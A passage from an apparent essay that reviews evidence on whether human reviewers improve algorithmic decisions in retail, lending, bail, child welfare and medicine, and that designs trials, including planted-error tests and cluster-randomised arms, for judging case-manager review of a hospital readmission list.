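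A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite overall result. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that profits were 4.92% higher when merchants could change the sales forecasts that went into the stock-control software than when the software ran without their changes. This may mean that people should correct a model's inputs instead of its outputs, for example by recording that a patient already has a nurse at home. But the two experiments also involved different decisions, which could explain the opposite results.

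The second experiment includes a real case similar to the two invented hospitals. Among products from large suppliers, Kesavan and colleagues found that merchants overrode the forecasts for 73% of high-margin products and 72% of low-margin ones. The overrides raised profits on the high-margin products but had no detectable effect on the low-margin ones. About 97% of the total gain came from the fifth of products that had earned the most the year before.

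Results from lending and the courts are also mixed. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) gave a random half of a group of lenders a slider for adjusting machine-generated credit scores. *Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021) reports that when lenders departed from the recommended amount of credit, late payments then fell more and sales orders were larger. But *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) estimates that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. Most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The average effect of oversight can therefore hide a few reviewers who help and many who don't, so it is worth recording who made each override.

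Studies that change the human's role without randomising it are much less informative. *The value of Man in AI and Man* covers a Chinese lender that relied on people alone until 2020, on AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and on both after that. A before–after comparison of these periods is unreliable because the borrowers and the economy probably changed too.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

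In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault accidentally created a test of oversight. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of going into care scored 18 or more, the tool flagged the call for investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

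The fault made the tool read some family records as zero, so some scores were wrong, though usually not by much. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen.

Staff investigated 66% of all flagged calls and 57% of those flagged in error. They did better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the rest. Their judgement seems to have been sound, because more than half of the calls they investigated despite scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other calls with such scores.

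Staff may not have noticed that the scores were faulty. They could still see the family's correct records in a separate system and had learned the job before the tool existed, so they may have judged many calls much as they always had. That independence is useful in an overseer, but they still investigated more than half of the calls that the tool had wrongly flagged.

De-Arteaga and colleagues consider access to the original records a key reason for the staff's success. A case manager who sees only names and risk scores would be unlikely to spot this kind of fault. The study covers only errors caused by bad data, and staff might be worse at noticing wrong scores that the model produces from correct data. The tool never decided alone, so the study can't show whether children were safer because staff could overrule it.

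### Trials that randomised the tool but not the oversight

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in a Colorado county. Teams of social workers could see the risk scores for a randomly chosen group of families but not for the rest, and they made the final decision in every case. The trial included 4,681 children. Among the 3,431 with enough follow-up, hospital visits for injuries averaged 0.21 per child without the tool and 0.06 fewer with it, a reduction of 29%.

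When the teams had the scores, they seem to have chosen better among the families they knew about. They didn't investigate more families overall, or more of the families with high scores. Their notes suggest that the scores left them more time for matters the tool didn't cover, such as what was new in the latest report.

The trial shows that the tool helped the staff, but it doesn't show whether they did better than the tool would have alone, because the law ruled out a group in which the tool made the decisions. The agency must investigate some allegations whatever the score, and it can't investigate other families on the score alone.

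Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened in the missing group. They assumed that the algorithm would have investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, the same share that staff investigated. They also favored the algorithm by assuming that children whom only the staff would have investigated would have come to no extra harm without an investigation. Even so, for any realistic benefit of an investigation, children did slightly better under staff with the tool than under the algorithm alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. In the abstract of a later version, they state without this caveat that people with the tool outperformed the algorithm.

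*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who could see a risk score made different decisions about the children at highest risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. This trial also randomised access to the score rather than the power to overrule it, so it doesn't measure the effect of that power either.

### Planting errors to see who catches them

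In routine work, AI may make too few errors for anyone to judge how well reviewers catch them. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, so a pathologist who accepted everything would have been right about 98% of the time. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports finding one fabrication in 50 AI drafts, a description of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors removed it and the least experienced left it in, but one error is far too few to estimate how often doctors catch them.

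Researchers can get around this by planting errors in the AI's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of whether doctors follow bad advice that they are free to ignore. (Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence against it.) The 44 doctors, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the ChatGPT suggestions offered to a randomly chosen group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, and that those who got the flawed suggestions did significantly worse.

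Biro and colleagues (2025) measured how many errors doctors caught by giving 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

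If these ranges describe the individual errors, seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged, and about six more edited it but left the error in. A hospital that used edits as a sign of careful review would have counted those six as successes.

Wrong AI suggestions mislead experienced radiologists less than inexperienced ones, but the experienced radiologists' accuracy still falls sharply. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time when the suggestion was wrong and 79.7% of the time otherwise. For very experienced readers, the figures were 45.5% and 82.3%.

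Other researchers have found less automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found it in its purest form in about 7% of cases. Time pressure seemed to make the resulting errors worse but didn't make the bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect a change in frequency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort. A hospital that requires a written reason for every override but none for an approval may therefore get fewer overrides than it should.

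A reviewer can catch an AI's errors but can also overturn its correct recommendations. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. A reviewer catches 30 of the errors but overturns 4% of the 950 correct recommendations, which is 38. The number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 58, although the reviewer would do fairly well on a test that counted only planted errors. The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues shows why a fair test needs both correct and incorrect recommendations. When the assistant's citations seemed to support its answer, doctors resisted wrong advice less often, but they also adopted correct advice more often (77% of the time instead of 34%).

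Planted errors may also differ from real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked AI systems to find them. The best system caught 71. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions of information from a paper. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and it's unknown how closely the planted errors match those in real papers.

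Case managers who review a readmission list may have the same trouble with omissions. If they see only the patients the software flagged, they can't notice someone it missed. A hospital could test for this by secretly removing some high-risk patients from the list and adding some who don't need help. It should tell staff that such tests take place, and correct every planted error after the review but before it affects a patient.

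### A three-arm trial for a readmission programme

None of these experiments measures what human oversight adds to a readmission programme. A three-arm trial could measure both that and the effect of the programme itself.

| Arm | Who gets referred | Service after referral |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | Patients whom ward staff would normally refer | The hospital's existing follow-up |
| AI with automatic referral | Everyone on the software's list | A month of calls, with visits for those who need them |
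| AI with human review | The software's list after case managers have changed it | The same calls and visits |

This is the previous section's four-arm design without the staff-alone arm, which isn't necessary for measuring either the programme effect or the oversight effect.

Both AI arms have to provide the same service after referral. Each should have the same number of places, so a case manager who removes one patient would choose another. Otherwise the trial could not separate the effect of better choices from the effect of fewer calls. Both arms also need enough staff to provide the service. In *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* (Becker's Hospital Review), Michael Pfeffer, a hospital executive, warns against scanning every patient for a disease without enough appointments to treat the patients found to have it. If automatic referral created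 a waiting list, patients in that arm could do worse because of the wait, even if the software had chosen well.

Patients should also hear the same explanation of why someone is calling. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested how far bank customers followed investment advice from AI alone and from AI working with a human in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*. Patients might similarly pay more attention to a call if they believe a nurse chose them for it. A hospital could reasonably count this effect as a benefit of oversight, but it would need to decide whether to do so before the trial starts, because the effect is different from choosing patients well.

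The trial should assign whole wards or hospitals to an arm. If case managers reviewed the list for only half the patients on a ward, what they learned could affect how they and the doctors treated the other half. The analysis should be by intention to treat, counting patients in their ward's arm even if a reviewer removed them from the list.

The investigators should publish their chosen outcomes and analysis plan in advance. The main outcome could be readmission to any hospital within 30 days, reported alongside deaths, observation stays and emergency visits. Doctors outside the programme should decide whether to admit returning patients. Readers need the plan to check whether the analysis changed later, as it can even in careful research. Grimon and Mills, for example, hadn't planned to limit their main hospital results to children referred in the trial's first year, but they disclosed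 the change and found similar results in the full sample.

### How many patients the trial would need

Suppose the readmission rate is 7.77% with automatic referral and 7.50% with human review. The difference of 0.27 points is a little over half the difference between the two groups in Kaiser Permanente's trial. The sample-size formula used for that trial gives

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0717 + 0.0694)}{0.0027^2} \approx 152{,}000$$

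patients in each arm. At the pace of Kaiser's trial, the two AI arms would take about 20 years to fill. The usual-care arm could be much smaller because the programme effect is probably larger. If the readmission rate under usual care were 8.2%, about 13,000 patients in that arm would be enough.

These figures assume that the trial assigns patients individually. Patients on the same ward share staff and routines, so their outcomes tend to be alike, and each additional patient from that ward provides less new information. The trial therefore has to multiply its sample size by

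$$1 + (m - 1) \times \text{ICC}$$

where $m$ is the number of patients in each ward or hospital. The ICC, or intracluster correlation, is the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between wards or hospitals. With a readmission rate of 7.5%, an ICC of 0.001 means that hospitals' underlying rates typically differ from the average by about 0.8 points. The values below are illustrative.

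| Unit assigned | Patients per unit | ICC | Multiplier | Patients per AI arm | Units per AI arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1 | – | 1 | 152,000 | 152,000 |
| Ward | 500 | 0.001 | 1.5 | 228,000 | 456 |
| Ward | 500 | 0.01 | 6.0 | 910,000 | 1,821 |
| Hospital | 5,000 | 0.001 | 6.0 | 912,000 | 182 |

Following more patients at the same hospitals helps only up to a point. With an ICC of 0.001, the trial would need at least 152 hospitals in each AI arm, however many patients each hospital treated. A single hospital system probably couldn't run a trial that large, but Medicare could in principle, since more than 2,800 hospitals are eligible for its readmission penalties.

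### Cheaper ways to test oversight

The car-parts experiment suggests a much smaller trial. If reviewers change the decision for one patient in ten, an overall effect of 0.27 points has to come from those patients, among whom it would be 2.7 points. The hospital could let a random half of the overrides take effect and block the rest. If 10.2% of these patients returned when the AI's decision stood and 7.5% when the reviewer's did, the trial would need about 3,500 overrides, from around 35,000 reviewed patients. But reviewers who know that half of their overrides won't count may work less carefully. The design also misses any benefit that doesn't come from an override, such as when a case manager tells a ward doctor about a problem in the record.

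Another option is a staggered roll-out, in which all the hospitals start with automatic referral and a lottery decides when each one adds human review. Each hospital then serves partly as its own comparison, so lasting differences between hospitals matter less. Every hospital also ends up with review, which may make the trial easier to accept. But most of the data with review come from later months, so the result depends on correctly adjusting for seasons and other changes over time. Staff might also start checking the list informally before their hospital's review begins. The trial would still need hundreds of thousands of patients to detect a difference of 0.27 points.

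A test with planted errors needs far fewer cases. About 100 planted errors would be enough to estimate the share that reviewers catch to within ten percentage points, and a similar number of correct recommendations would give a rough idea of how often reviewers wrongly overturn them. The test doesn't measure the effect on patients, and it is more useful for exposing bad oversight than for proving that oversight works. If reviewers miss most planted errors, review probably adds little, unless they know things the software doesn't, as the buyers did about new parts. If they catch nearly all of them, real errors may still be too rare or too minor for catching them to prevent many readmissions.

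A hospital can also have independent clinicians judge the decisions directly. They would read the records of a few hundred patients on whom the software and the case managers disagreed, without knowing which choices were the software's, and decide who should have got the calls. This is quick and safe, but the clinicians may overlook the same things as the case managers. They can probably recognise very ill patients more easily than patients whom a phone call would keep out of hospital. Kesavan and colleagues found a similar problem in retail, where more accurate forecasts didn't necessarily bring higher profits.

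Planting errors seems the best first experiment, because it is cheap and could reveal problems that the hospital should fix before paying for a large trial.

### Is it ethical to remove the reviewer?

One objection to the automatic arm is that some patients will suffer from mistakes that a person would have caught. How serious this is depends on the decision. If software wrongly leaves someone off a list for extra phone calls, that person still gets usual care, and ward staff can still arrange anything the patient clearly needs. If it wrongly clears a patient to go home, the patient could die. A trial without human review should be limited to decisions like the phone list, where patients still get usual care after an error.

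De-Arteaga and colleagues write that it would be unethical to reproduce the Allegheny fault in a randomised trial. They are surely right, since it would mean deliberately giving staff wrong information about children who might be in danger. Automatic referral to a call service involves no deliberate errors and much less risk.

The objection also depends on review making patients safer, which the trial would test. The car-parts buyers made the results worse on average, and case managers could do the same by giving places to patients who don't need them. If nobody knows which arm is better, patients in the automatic arm aren't giving up a known benefit.

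A low-risk decision can still be unfair. Grimon and Mills estimated that relying on their algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff investigated without it. A readmission programme might unfairly leave people out, for example because they had seldom seen a doctor and had few diagnoses on record.

A hospital can look for this by first running the AI silently. The software produces its list every day, but nobody involved in care sees it, and case managers choose patients as usual. The hospital can then check whom the software would have missed and identify groups for whom automatic referral looks unsafe or unfair. A silent run can't show how patients would have fared under the software's choices, and as in the court study, the range of possible outcomes may be wide. The hospital could next run a trial that keeps human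 review for those groups and randomises the other patients, with an independent committee that monitors deaths and can stop the trial.
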